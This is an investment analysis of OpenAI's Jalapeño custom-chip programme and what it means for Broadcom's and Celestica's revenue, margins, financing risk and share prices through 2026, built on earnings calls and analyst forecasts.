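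The launch gave investors little new information. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had already disclosed the delivery of the silicon, the production date and the commitment for 2027. The only addition that might have mattered was OpenAI's claim about performance per watt, which it made without giving a figure. A very efficient chip would make OpenAI more likely to complete all ten gigawatts. The simplest explanation is therefore that investors had already priced in the programme, although their doubts had probably reduced the value they placed on it since October.

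The reduction those doubts had caused is much harder to estimate. The best test would be how the shares responded to a change in the size of OpenAI's order on a day with no other news about Broadcom. October 13, 2025 came close, and the shares rose about five percentage points more than the sector that day. Tan gave the later figures for 2027 on earnings calls, together with forecasts for the whole company, so their effect on the share price can't be separated from that of the forecasts.

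## How OpenAI's orders become Broadcom revenue

OpenAI plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño hardware in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. Morningstar's launch-day forecast implies a price of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Broadcom would receive $13 billion to $26 billion for 2027 and at least $50 billion to $100 billion for 2028. It would keep roughly 60% of that revenue after paying for the hardware. The price per gigawatt is an assumption because the companies have not published one. The figure Hock Tan gave in September is well above most of Morningstar's range.

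### Morningstar's forecast

On the day of the launch, Morningstar put Broadcom's fair value at $650 a share, 70% above that day's close. It expected Broadcom's AI revenue to reach $125 billion in 2027 and $200 billion in 2028, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the main buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI alone were due to receive 20 gigawatts over two years, which Morningstar thought would bring in $200 billion to $400 billion, or $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt.

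Broadcom's estimated revenue of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt covers only what it sells, mainly accelerators and networking chips. Jensen Huang has estimated that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so Broadcom would receive between a sixth and two fifths of the total. At about 800,000 Jalapeño chips per gigawatt, Broadcom would receive $12,500 to $25,000 per accelerator, including each accelerator's share of the networking.

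At the top of the range, $20 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic and OpenAI would spend $400 billion, but Morningstar forecasts only $325 billion in revenue from all customers for 2027 and 2028 combined. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the two would spend $200 billion, leaving $125 billion to come from Google, Meta and other customers, which is plausible. Morningstar also saw "upside" if Broadcom delivered all 20 gigawatts, so its forecast presumably assumed fewer.

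### Broadcom's September figures

Broadcom published its next results on September 2, ten weeks after the launch. Revenue for the quarter that ended on August 2 was $29.6 billion (Broadcom, 2026). AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion, more than three times the figure a year earlier.

Tan told analysts that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter, according to the call transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The quantity was probably small, because OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in late August, and Tan spoke of "production shipments" of Google's newest TPU but only of shipping Jalapeño. OpenAI's next goal was 100 megawatts, according to SemiAnalysis. At Morningstar's implied prices, that would bring Broadcom $1 billion to $2 billion, compared with the $58 billion of AI revenue it expected in fiscal 2026.

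Tan then went through the largest customers one by one:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | first shipments | 1.3 GW | over 5 GW |
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| Meta | production shipments begin | part of 3 GW | rest of 3 GW |
| Google | no gigawatt figure | tens of billions of dollars | tens of billions of dollars |
| Broadcom's AI revenue forecast (fiscal years) | $58 billion | $115 billion | $230 billion |

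On these plans, Anthropic will be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and 2028, and OpenAI will be second in 2028. The two labs' total for those years is 21.3 gigawatts, compared with Morningstar's 20, but OpenAI accounts for only 6.3 gigawatts of that total.

OpenAI's 2027 figure is firmer than its 2028 figure because OpenAI has committed to it by contract. For 2028, Tan claimed only "line of sight", meaning Broadcom can see where the demand should come from. The 2028 figure also depends on a second chip, which was still approaching tape-out in September.

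### The price of a gigawatt

On the call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that Broadcom would get $11 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt. He counted about 10 gigawatts for all of Broadcom's customers in 2027 and about 20 in 2028, and divided revenue of $115 billion and $230 billion by those figures.

Tan accepted the count but not the assumption that customers would have all 30 gigawatts running within two fiscal years. They first need land, power and finished buildings. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Tan as confident Broadcom "will ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors" in that time, whether or not customers have deployed all 30 gigawatts. If that revenue comes from fewer gigawatts, each gigawatt must bring in more than Rasgon calculated.

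Later on the call, Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho asked how the figure would change with newer chips. Tan answered that Broadcom's content was worth $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and would stay at that level. Newer chips cost more, but each draws more power, so a gigawatt powers fewer of them.

| Estimate | Billion dollars per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, June | 10–20 | Broadcom's sales to Anthropic and OpenAI |
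| Rasgon, September | 11–12 | Broadcom's AI revenue forecasts divided by all planned gigawatts |
| Tan, September | 20–30 | Broadcom's content |
| First financing deal for Anthropic, June | 35 | A one-gigawatt deployment |

Tan's range is hard to reconcile with the rest of the call. At $20 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts and OpenAI's 1.3 would bring in $126 billion in 2027, more than Broadcom's total AI revenue forecast for the year, even without any sales to Google or Meta. Over both years, the forecast revenue would cover only 11.5 to 17 of the 30 gigawatts. Tan had said he expected deployment to come in "somewhat less" than 30, which hardly suggests a shortfall of about half.

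Tan may privately expect much longer delays than that, or the revenue forecast may be very low. "Content" may also include more than semiconductors. Tan mentioned that some customers order finished racks rather than chips, whereas his March forecast covered "chips, just chips", as quoted in TheStreet Pro's *Broadcom and OpenAI Make an AI Chip Splash with Jalapeño*. If the racks count towards the $20 billion to $30 billion but not towards AI semiconductor revenue, the numbers conflict less.

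Tan's reply to Rasgon also points to a lower price. Rasgon had said that a competitor's equivalent figure was around $40 billion, and Tan replied that a custom chip costs less than half as much as a GPU. That implies a figure below $20 billion, which fits both Rasgon's figure and Morningstar's range.

### OpenAI's share of Broadcom's AI revenue

OpenAI's share of the forecasts depends heavily on which price is right. The table uses 5 gigawatts for 2028, although Tan said "over 5".

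| Assumed price per gigawatt | 1.3 GW in 2027 | Share of $115 billion | 5 GW in 2028 | Share of $230 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $13 billion | 11% | $50 billion | 22% |
| $11.5 billion | $15 billion | 13% | $57.5 billion | 25% |
| $20 billion | $26 billion | 23% | $100 billion | 43% |
| $30 billion | $39 billion | 34% | $150 billion | 65% |

Anthropic intends to deploy twice as much as OpenAI in 2028, so if both pay a similar price and keep to their plans, OpenAI can't account for more than a third of Broadcom's AI revenue that year. For 2027, the equivalent limit is 21%. Google and Meta will also contribute to Broadcom's AI revenue, which lowers both limits.

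A simpler method doesn't require a price per gigawatt. If all customers pay about the same per gigawatt and face similar delays, OpenAI's share of the revenue equals its share of the gigawatts. With Rasgon's totals, OpenAI would go from a minor customer in 2026 to 13% of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027 (1.3 of 10 gigawatts) and 25% in 2028 (5 of 20 gigawatts). These are probably the best single estimates, though customers may well pay different prices.

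The timing of shipments adds another uncertainty. Broadcom's fiscal 2027 began on November 2, 2026 and ends around the end of October 2027. SemiAnalysis expected most of Jalapeño's 2027 production to come at the end of the calendar year, which falls in Broadcom's fiscal 2028. If half of the 1.3 gigawatts shipped after October, OpenAI's contribution to fiscal 2027 would fall to between $6.5 billion and $13 billion, or 6% to 11% of the forecast.

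Two things could reduce this effect. Broadcom has to deliver chips before OpenAI can switch on the racks, so some sales should come before the deployments. Tan also said of the gigawatts that "we're talking about fiscal years", so the 1.3 gigawatts may already refer to Broadcom's fiscal year. Even so, a delay of a few months could move billions of dollars from one fiscal year to the next without changing how much OpenAI eventually buys.

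### From revenue to profit

Broadcom's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to August 2, down from 77.1% in the previous quarter and 78.4% a year earlier. The company forecast about 73% for the following quarter.

Most of the latest fall came from within the chip business. Amie Thuener, the new finance chief, first told analysts that the chip segment's gross margin was 76%, then corrected this to 67%, which fits the company's accounts. The margin had been about 70% a quarter earlier.

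Broadcom's AI sales had shifted towards its less profitable custom chips, which brought in about $12.2 billion, or 73% of AI revenue, up from roughly $6.5 billion in the previous quarter. Networking revenue rose only slightly, to about $4.5 billion. In June, Tan had expected networking to settle closer to 30% of AI revenue over time, according to MarketBeat, but it fell from almost 40% to 27% in a single quarter. Tan now expects networking to grow as fast as custom chips over the next few years, which would stop the shift towards custom chips from lowering the margin further.

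Memory is the other cause Thuener named. Each new accelerator carries more high-bandwidth memory, which Broadcom has to buy. This can lower Broadcom's gross margin without reducing what it earns per chip. Suppose Broadcom sells a chip for $100 that costs $35 to make, a gross margin of 65%. If it adds $30 of memory and raises the price by $30, it still earns $65, but on a price of $130, so the margin drops to 50%.

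Broadcom's forecast for the quarter to November 1 suggests that each extra dollar of AI revenue adds roughly 62 cents of gross profit. The company expected total revenue to rise by $5.2 billion to $34.8 billion, with AI accounting for almost all of the increase. At a gross margin of 73%, gross profit would rise by about $3.2 billion. Because the forecast is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 58 to 65 cents per dollar. Jalapeño's own margin is unknown and could be lower, since Broadcom has no earlier production run of the chip to learn from.

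At Morningstar's implied prices and a gross margin of 60%, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would bring Broadcom $8 billion to $16 billion in gross profit, and 5 gigawatts in 2028 would bring $30 billion to $60 billion. After tax at Broadcom's current rate of 16%, the 2028 profit would be worth about $5 to $10 per share, if Broadcom can serve OpenAI without spending much more on research and staff. Tan expects total earnings of more than $30 per share in fiscal 2028.

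Over several years, all ten gigawatts would bring in $100 billion to $200 billion of revenue and, by the same method, $50 billion to $100 billion of profit after tax. The $150 billion used earlier to illustrate the programme's value therefore looks high. Investors who valued it at that much in October 2025 must have expected a higher price per gigawatt or more orders after 2029. OpenAI's orders also can't account for much of Morningstar's optimism about the shares, because the gap between the closing price on June 24 and Morningstar's figure of $650 was worth almost $1.3 trillion across all of Broadcom's shares.

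### Operating costs can't shrink forever

Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at the operating margin, which had reached a record 67.9%. Gross margin had fallen by 3.4 percentage points over the past year. But operating costs had barely grown while revenue nearly doubled, so their share of revenue fell by 5.7 points, from 12.8% to 7.1%. This more than offset the fall in gross margin and raised the operating margin.

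That saving can't continue at the same rate, because operating costs are already down to about 7% of revenue. Broadcom forecasts an operating margin of 66% for the next quarter, nearly two points lower than in the quarter just ended, with revenue growing by about 18% and operating profit by 14%. This forecast supports the worry that investors may have had after the June results.

Profits would still grow enormously if the AI forecasts came true. If Broadcom's AI revenue reached $230 billion in fiscal 2028, its other businesses stayed at their current size, and each extra dollar of AI revenue still earned 62 cents before operating costs, gross margin would fall to about 67.5%. With operating costs of $12 billion, somewhat above today's annual rate, the operating margin would be about 63% and earnings would be roughly $30 per share. Broadcom could therefore meet Tan's target even if its operating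 margin fell by a few points, but it would need nearly all of the forecast AI revenue.

### Ten gigawatts by 2029

OpenAI plans to deploy ten gigawatts in total. If it installs a small amount in 2026, 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and 5 in 2028, it will have at most 3.7 left for 2029, so it could finish at a slower pace that year. But this schedule leaves about 87% of the hardware for 2028 and 2029, so by the end of 2027 investors will have seen little evidence that OpenAI can deploy 5 gigawatts in a year.

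OpenAI also needs the money to pay for its hardware. In June, the financing scheme that Broadcom set up with Apollo and Blackstone closed its first deal, which provided $35 billion for one gigawatt of Anthropic's hardware. At the same cost per gigawatt, OpenAI's 6.3 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028 would require about $220 billion. Broadcom announced no similar deal for OpenAI on the September call. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked whether the scheme would finance most of the labs' 2028 hardware, and Thuener replied that Broadcom would decide case by case.

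Tan justifies helping by arguing that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. If so, a little over a year's revenue would cover the $35 billion, not counting the cost of electricity, staff and training new models. Lenders would still have to believe that OpenAI can find enough paying users to earn that much from every gigawatt it adds. Tan admitted to having "less clarity" about OpenAI's finances than about Anthropic's, which he expected to become clearer once Anthropic went public.

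Broadcom carries part of the risk. In some deals it may give a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover losses if the hardware is worth less than the lenders assumed. Thuener called such guarantees modest and low-risk. Jack Adair of the research firm Melius noted that Broadcom's latest quarterly filing put the maximum exposure on the first deal at about $29 billion, more than four fifths of the amount financed. Broadcom would lose that much only in an extreme case, but if it gave similar guarantees for OpenAI, it could book a sale and later have to pay back some of the money, a risk that gross margin doesn't reflect.

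### Which June forecasts held up

Broadcom slightly beat the short-term forecasts it had made in June. The longer-term figures below are still forecasts, so the comparison shows only how expectations changed.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, quarter to August 2 | $16 billion forecast | $16.7 billion actual |
| Gross margin, same quarter | about 74% forecast | 75% actual |
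| AI revenue, fiscal 2026 | $56 billion | $58 billion |
| AI revenue, fiscal 2027 | over $100 billion (Broadcom), $125 billion (Morningstar) | $115 billion (Broadcom) |
| AI revenue, fiscal 2028 | $200 billion (Morningstar) | $230 billion (Broadcom) |
| OpenAI's deployment in 2027 | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW |

Morningstar was right that Broadcom's June guidance for fiscal 2027 was conservative, though its own forecast was $10 billion above Broadcom's new one. Its 2028 forecast was $30 billion below Broadcom's. Over the two years, Morningstar expected $325 billion and Broadcom now expects $345 billion, so they differ mainly over timing. Tan said Broadcom had secured the supplies it needed for both years and that demand exceeded the 2027 forecast. He named memory, the substrates on which chips sit, and factory capacity for advanced chips as possible bottlenecks. A Broadcom plant in Singapore will start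 making substrates in fiscal 2027.

Despite the higher forecasts, the shares slipped about 1% to around $360 in trading after the results, according to CRN. A week later they stood at $364.38. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, attributed that price partly to news that OpenAI was also working with Samsung. Analysts' average price target was $533 at the time, so Morningstar's $650 was optimistic even among those who recommended the stock.

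By December 1 the shares had fallen to $341.86, about 18 times the earnings analysts expected for fiscal 2027, according to *Broadcom Is Building OpenAI’s Secret Answer to Nvidia* (Sirois, 2026). That is 11 times the $30 per share that Tan expects Broadcom to earn in fiscal 2028. Investors who fully believed that forecast would probably pay more for a company doubling its AI revenue every year. Sirois, who owns the shares and keeps buying them, sees the low price as an opportunity but worries that Broadcom depends on so few customers.

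On December 9, Broadcom is due to report results for the quarter that ended on November 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). The results will show whether AI revenue reached the $21.7 billion that Broadcom forecast. Thuener said in September that the company didn't intend to update its 2027 and 2028 forecasts every quarter, so investors may have to wait longer for new figures on OpenAI.

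## What could cost Broadcom the work

Broadcom is unlikely to lose OpenAI's second chip, which was already close to tape-out in September 2026. OpenAI could give later chips to another supplier or do more of the design itself, but the more immediate risk is that it can't pay for all the hardware it plans to install. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two Broadcom customers that need outside financing, account for about 70% of the gigawatts that Broadcom's customers plan to add in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom's shares fell about 10% between the launch and December 1, but little of that drop was due to news about OpenAI.

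### MediaTek and Google's chips

In June, investors were more worried about Broadcom's work for Google than about its work for OpenAI. Morningstar wrote on launch day that competition for the design of Google's TPU had put pressure on Broadcom's shares, and it counted the OpenAI orders as a reason to worry less. The competitor was MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips, which Google was bringing in as a second supplier of the same kind of part.

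Reports that MediaTek would work on Google's next TPU date back to March 2025, when TechNode (2025) relayed a story from The Information. In April 2026, Google unveiled the eighth generation as two chips, the v8i for inference, which Broadcom supplies, and the v8t for training, which involves MediaTek. Google designs the v8t's compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and MediaTek provides the die that moves data in and out, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026).

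Counterpoint thinks Google brought in MediaTek mainly because of the price of memory. Broadcom normally buys the high-bandwidth memory for a customer's chip and adds a 15–20% markup, whereas Google buys the memory itself for the chips it makes with MediaTek. Counterpoint expects shipments of those chips to grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028. That would give MediaTek 26% of shipments of custom AI chips for servers, second only to Broadcom.

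On Broadcom's June 3 call, an analyst asked whether its long-term agreement with Google guaranteed a fixed amount of business or a share of it. Hock Tan would only say that Google had committed to "a very substantial dollar amount", according to MarketBeat. Google could therefore buy that amount from Broadcom and still give MediaTek most of any growth beyond it.

Two weeks later, J.P. Morgan rejected reports that Google and Broadcom had delayed or cancelled their work on the ninth-generation TPU. *AVGO Stock Jumps* (Bhowmik, 2026) reported that the bank told clients to be "aggressive buyers" of Broadcom and that the shares closed up 4.3% that day. Daily moves of that size were ordinary for Broadcom in June.

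On June 23, the day before the launch, TrendForce's *MediaTek Seen Raising Prices 10–20%, Reportedly Wins TPU v9 Orders* (2026) passed on a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that MediaTek had won major orders for Google's ninth-generation TPU. The competition was over SerDes, the high-speed circuits that send data between chips. Google had wanted a 448G version, which Broadcom was betting on, but engineers were struggling with its signal quality, power use and heat. MediaTek offered a slower 336G version that could be ready sooner. J.P. Morgan and the Commercial Times could both be right, since Google may divide the ninth generation between two suppliers as it did the eighth.

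Morningstar replied that using several suppliers is normal for AI hardware and that it had expected Google to do so. It thought Broadcom would keep "the lion's share" of TPU volume for at least five years because of its technology. Counterpoint's numbers make this plausible up to 2028. Broadcom would need to ship more than 5 million TPUs in 2028 to stay ahead of MediaTek, and Anthropic alone plans to add 10 gigawatts of them. If each TPU uses about as much power as a Jalapeño chip, 10 gigawatts is roughly 8 million chips. Morningstar's forecast therefore depends heavily on Anthropic, and nobody has published orders that would support it after 2028.

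Events since June have mostly favored Broadcom. In September, Tan told analysts that Broadcom was shipping the v8i ahead of MediaTek's v8t, although work on the v8t had started earlier (Statementdog). Tan had a stake in the comparison, but DIGITIMES also reported in October that problems producing glass substrates might delay MediaTek's ninth-generation TPU.

OpenAI could follow Google's example by buying Jalapeño's memory directly. Broadcom would lose any markup on the memory but keep the rest of the work. OpenAI already deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, having signed letters of intent with both in 2025 for memory for its Stargate data centers.

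### What OpenAI disclosed about Samsung

On September 9, 2026, Harrison Kim, head of OpenAI Korea, told reporters in Seoul that OpenAI and Samsung were cooperating on "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Kim gave no details, and Samsung said it couldn't confirm information about customers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026).

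OpenAI didn't say whether Samsung would make some of the Jalapeño chips or a different processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* took Kim to mean that Samsung's factories would work alongside TSMC's, which would suggest that OpenAI expects to need an enormous number of chips. "Joint production" sounds like manufacturing, but "research" could mean almost anything. Kim might also have meant memory, which Samsung already sells to Broadcom.

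Ehsan argued that investors should look at each layer of the work separately:

| Layer | Who does it for Jalapeño | What a larger role for Samsung could cost Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Design | OpenAI with Broadcom | Most of its custom-chip revenue from that generation |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Little, as long as Broadcom still prepares the design |
| Memory | Suppliers such as Samsung and SK Hynix | Any markup, if OpenAI buys directly |
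| Networking | Broadcom | Nothing, unless OpenAI also changes its switches |

A second factory might even help Broadcom, because a shortage of factory capacity is one of the limits on its sales. When an analyst asked in June whether Broadcom might use other manufacturers, Tan said only that it had secured enough supply for 2026 and 2027.

But manufacturing and design aren't completely separate. Engineers draw a chip's physical layout for one particular factory process, so they would have to redo much of it before Samsung could make a chip designed for TSMC. OpenAI could ask Broadcom to do that work, or it could use the move to try another design partner. Ehsan thinks Broadcom would be in real trouble only if OpenAI gave Samsung the design of Jalapeño's successor or chose another company's technology to connect its accelerators. OpenAI had not announced either.

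### If OpenAI does more of the design

OpenAI already does the core design and helps design the racks. To do without Broadcom, it would have to take over the physical layout and find another source for the specialized circuits Broadcom contributes. Tan says these include the links between pieces of silicon, the connections to high-bandwidth memory, and SerDes. OpenAI would also need people to manage packaging and testing and to reserve scarce factory capacity.

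Other companies license some of this, including SerDes and memory circuits. Combining everything into a chip that works the first time is harder. A mistake found after tape-out can delay the chip by months, because the factory has to make a corrected version. Tan claims that Broadcom has consistently taken Google's TPUs from definition to production without such corrections.

Google has been developing TPUs for about ten years and still uses outside partners, whereas OpenAI has been working on chips for two or three. If OpenAI follows the same path, it will probably start by taking over the compute die and buying its own memory, leaving a partner to handle the connections. If the AI models that OpenAI used on Jalapeño become good at physical layout, OpenAI could make this change much sooner than Google did.

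Tan said in September that Broadcom was "deep in development" with OpenAI on the second chip and that the two companies were also developing the third. OpenAI sounded less definite about the third in August, when it said only that plans were starting to take shape, according to Axios. The two accounts are compatible, but if the third chip is still in early planning, OpenAI would have plenty of time to change suppliers.

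The second chip is much safer for Broadcom. Jalapeño will probably take about two years to get from tape-out to large volumes, and on a similar schedule the second chip would get there around the end of 2028. Changing the design partner now would mean redoing nearly finished work, so OpenAI probably couldn't replace Broadcom before the third chip. Most of that chip's sales would come in 2029 or later.

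OpenAI could also buy fewer of its own chips. Richard Ho, its vice president of hardware, told Axios that Jalapeño was only part of OpenAI's computing supply, along with hardware from Nvidia, AMD and others. In October, DIGITIMES reported that OpenAI might also become a customer for Google's TPUs. Broadcom would still earn money from TPUs it had helped build, but not from MediaTek's.

Anthropic, a larger customer than OpenAI, confirmed in August that it was looking into designing its own chips. It now uses TPUs that Broadcom supplies. It could hire Broadcom to help design its chips, as OpenAI did, but it could also choose another company.

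### Whether OpenAI can pay

By October 2025, OpenAI had announced plans for at least 26 gigawatts of hardware, RTÉ reported: ten with Broadcom, at least ten with Nvidia and six with AMD. Jensen Huang estimated that data centers cost $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which would put the total at about $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, only a small part of that. Some of the 26 gigawatts were not firm orders, and OpenAI can spread the cost over several years.

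OpenAI forecasts that it will burn cash for years. Its filing for a public offering is confidential, so investors can't yet compare its commitments with audited accounts. Delaying the offering to 2027 postpones the publication of those accounts and the money OpenAI would raise from new shareholders.

Broadcom is therefore helping to raise the money. In October 2026 it was arranging more than $50 billion to pay for OpenAI's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Now Finance's *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持*. Apollo and Blackstone were again among the possible lenders. Talks were at an early stage, but the companies hoped to complete a deal by year-end.

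That deal could cover up to several gigawatts. If OpenAI's hardware cost $35 billion per gigawatt, as Anthropic's does, $50 billion would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts, almost exactly what OpenAI plans to deploy in 2027. Spread over three gigawatts, $50 billion would be about $17 billion per gigawatt, which might pay for Broadcom's chips but not for everything else in the data center.

In June, Broadcom backed the two senior parts of the $35 billion deal for Anthropic, which are repaid first. Quartz (2026) put them at $6 billion and $24 billion, consistent with Broadcom's maximum exposure of about $29 billion. Campbell and Pau wrote in The Information that the arrangement was a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals were for Nvidia, which has more money.

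If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion of a $50 billion deal for OpenAI, its maximum exposure would rise by about $41 billion to roughly $70 billion. Broadcom had $24 billion of cash at the start of August and was generating almost $14 billion of free cash flow a quarter. It would lose the full $70 billion only if both labs stopped paying and their hardware became nearly worthless.

A guarantee on OpenAI's hardware could be riskier than one on Anthropic's. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google or its cloud customers might want the TPUs. Only OpenAI plans to use Jalapeño, so lenders might struggle to find another buyer with the right software and buildings.

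Tan compared OpenAI and Anthropic to "two geniuses in the middle of outer Mongolia" who need help getting to college. Broadcom's four other custom-chip customers can pay for their own hardware, but the two labs account for about 63% of the gigawatts that Broadcom's customers plan for 2027 and 75% for 2028. If all customers pay a similar price per gigawatt, the two labs would provide about $72 billion of the $115 billion in AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027, and $173 billion of the $230 billion for fiscal 2028. Broadcom's two smallest custom-chip customers had placed orders worth only $6 billion by June.

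Broadcom could survive a partial setback at OpenAI fairly easily. If OpenAI took only half of its planned 5 gigawatts in 2028, Broadcom would lose roughly $29 billion of revenue and about $3 of earnings per share, a tenth of the earnings Tan expects for fiscal 2028. Broadcom could probably offer some of the unused memory and factory capacity to other customers if OpenAI cut its order before the chips were made. A general shortage of financing would be much worse, because Anthropic would probably have to cut its orders too.

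Vivek Arya of Bank of America said on the September call that OpenAI and Anthropic often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and that those companies may prefer other chips. Tan agreed that this was true in the short term but expected both labs to run their own data centers eventually. The labs would then be freer to choose Broadcom's chips, but would have to finance more of the buildings themselves.

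### Broadcom's shares from June to December

Broadcom's shares recovered during the summer, then lost those gains before OpenAI disclosed its work with Samsung. The August figure below comes from Ehsan's calculation that the shares fell 13.74% in the month to September 9.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change from June 24 close |
|---|---|---|
| June 24 | $381.30 | |
| June 26 | about $365 | −4% |
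| Around August 10 | about $422 | +11% |
| September 9 | $364.38 | −4% |
| November 30 | $327.08 | −14% |
| December 1 | $341.86 | −10% |

Ehsan attributed part of the fall before September 9 to uncertainty about Samsung, but the timing makes this doubtful. Broadcom had already fallen to around $360 by the evening of September 2, a week before Kim spoke in Seoul, and it closed slightly higher than that on the day of the disclosure. Samsung may still have prevented a gain in Broadcom's stock.

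Broadcom's share movement on September 2 had more to do with the company as a whole. The shares dropped more than 5% in late trading because of its revenue forecast for the next quarter, according to Webull, then recovered to finish the session down 0.82%, according to INDmoney. Tan had also confirmed OpenAI's plans for 2027 and given a larger figure for 2028 on the same call, so OpenAI probably contributed to the recovery.

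Investors sold AI shares generally during the autumn. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Broadcom fell 10% between September 9 and November 30. The periods don't match exactly, and Broadcom may have risen in late September before falling further. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that doubts about OpenAI hurt Broadcom more than the sell-off hurt other chip companies.

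The two causes also overlap. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% as investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). OpenAI needs lenders to stay confident for several more years, so such worries make its orders less certain even on days with no news about OpenAI.

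## What the chip means for Celestica

Celestica plans to deliver its first racks for Jalapeño in late 2026 and to build them in volume in 2027. Its chief executive, Rob Mionis, expects several billion dollars in revenue from OpenAI in 2027, out of a total of about $40 billion. That would make OpenAI one of Celestica's larger customers, but probably not the largest. Celestica's shares rose 3.2% on the morning of the launch, more than Broadcom's 0.8%, perhaps because investors had heard less about Celestica's part in the project. By late July, Celestica's shares were well below their June prices, even though the company had raised its forecasts.

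### Building other companies' hardware

Celestica is a contract manufacturer that builds electronics for other companies. Its larger division makes servers, storage equipment and network switches for data centers, mostly for hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies. That division brought in $3.81 billion of the $4.70 billion in second-quarter revenue that Celestica (2026) reported. The rest came from customers in fields such as aerospace, health care and chipmaking equipment.

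Out of every $100 of sales in that quarter, Celestica had $11.50 left after the direct cost of making its products and $8.20 after its other operating costs, according to the transcript of the earnings call (Celestica, 2026). These figures leave out some items, such as employees' stock awards. The equivalent figures for Broadcom are about $75 and $68. Much of the price of a server covers parts that other companies make, and a hyperscaler that dislikes the price can try another manufacturer. Some customers were moving production back to Celestica because it could start up complex products reliably, according to *Celestica Inc.* (deltasheets, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the results, but they could presumably move it away again.

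Celestica earns more on products that it designs as well as builds. This business, which it calls Hardware Platform Solutions, made up 41% of second-quarter revenue. On the call, Tim Long of Barclays thought most of the new programmes would be of this kind. Mandeep Chawla, the finance chief, confirmed this only for network switches, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's racks will earn more or less than the company's average.

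### Racks without the chips

OpenAI's programme is expected to use "consigned silicon", according to deltasheets. This means the customer buys the chips and hands them to the manufacturer, which charges only for the other parts and the work, so the cost of the chips never appears in the manufacturer's revenue.

Mionis's forecast fits the view that Celestica doesn't buy Broadcom's parts and resell them inside finished racks. He described the OpenAI and AMD racks as "several billion-dollar opportunities" for 2027. At Morningstar's implied prices, Broadcom's parts for OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would cost $13 billion to $26 billion. If Celestica resold those parts, its revenue from OpenAI would be far more than several billion dollars, unless it were building only a small fraction of the racks.

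Consignment lowers Celestica's revenue and raises its margin, while buying and reselling memory has the opposite effect on Broadcom. A profit of $9 is 9% of the price of a $100 rack, but only 1.8% if the price also includes $400 of accelerators passed on at cost. Revenue is therefore a poor way to compare Celestica's gains from two programmes if only one uses consigned chips.

The arrangement also protects Celestica if OpenAI runs short of money. At the end of June, Celestica had about $2.3 billion in cash and available credit, far less than a year's supply of Jalapeño chips would cost. It still has to pay for factories and other parts in advance. It planned to spend about $1 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and its inventory had grown by $700 million in three months to $3.4 billion. But it has no exposure on the scale of Broadcom's guarantees to lenders.

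### What a billion dollars of orders would do

OpenAI hasn't published the value of any order, so the billion dollars in this example is invented. The Celestica figures use the company's outlook at the time of the launch, which was for 2026 revenue of $19 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 8.1%. Broadcom's annual figures are its results for the quarter to early May multiplied by four.

| | Celestica | Broadcom |
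|---|---|---|
| Market value in June, before the launch | $42.9 billion | $1.81 trillion |
| Annual revenue | $19 billion | about $89 billion |
| An extra $1 billion as a share of revenue | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Operating profit on the extra $1 billion | about $81 million | about $620 million |
| Increase in annual operating profit | about 5% | about 1% |

Broadcom would earn nearly eight times as much from the order as Celestica, since it keeps roughly 62 cents of each extra dollar of AI revenue, assuming its operating costs stay the same. But the order would hardly change Broadcom's total profit, which is already very large. Broadcom was worth 42 times as much as Celestica, with less than five times the revenue.

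If the order repeated every year and investors kept paying the same multiple of profit, Celestica's shares would rise by about 5% and Broadcom's by about 1%. A one-time order would be worth far less to either company.

The two companies' shares rose in roughly that proportion on June 24, but the example doesn't explain the difference in their gains well, because they won't receive equal orders. If "several billion" means $3 billion to $5 billion, OpenAI would account for 7.5% to 12.5% of Celestica's 2027 revenue. For Broadcom, $13 billion to $26 billion would be about 8% to 16% of total revenue, assuming it meets its AI forecast and its other businesses stay at their current size. OpenAI therefore looks at least as important to Broadcom as to Celestica.

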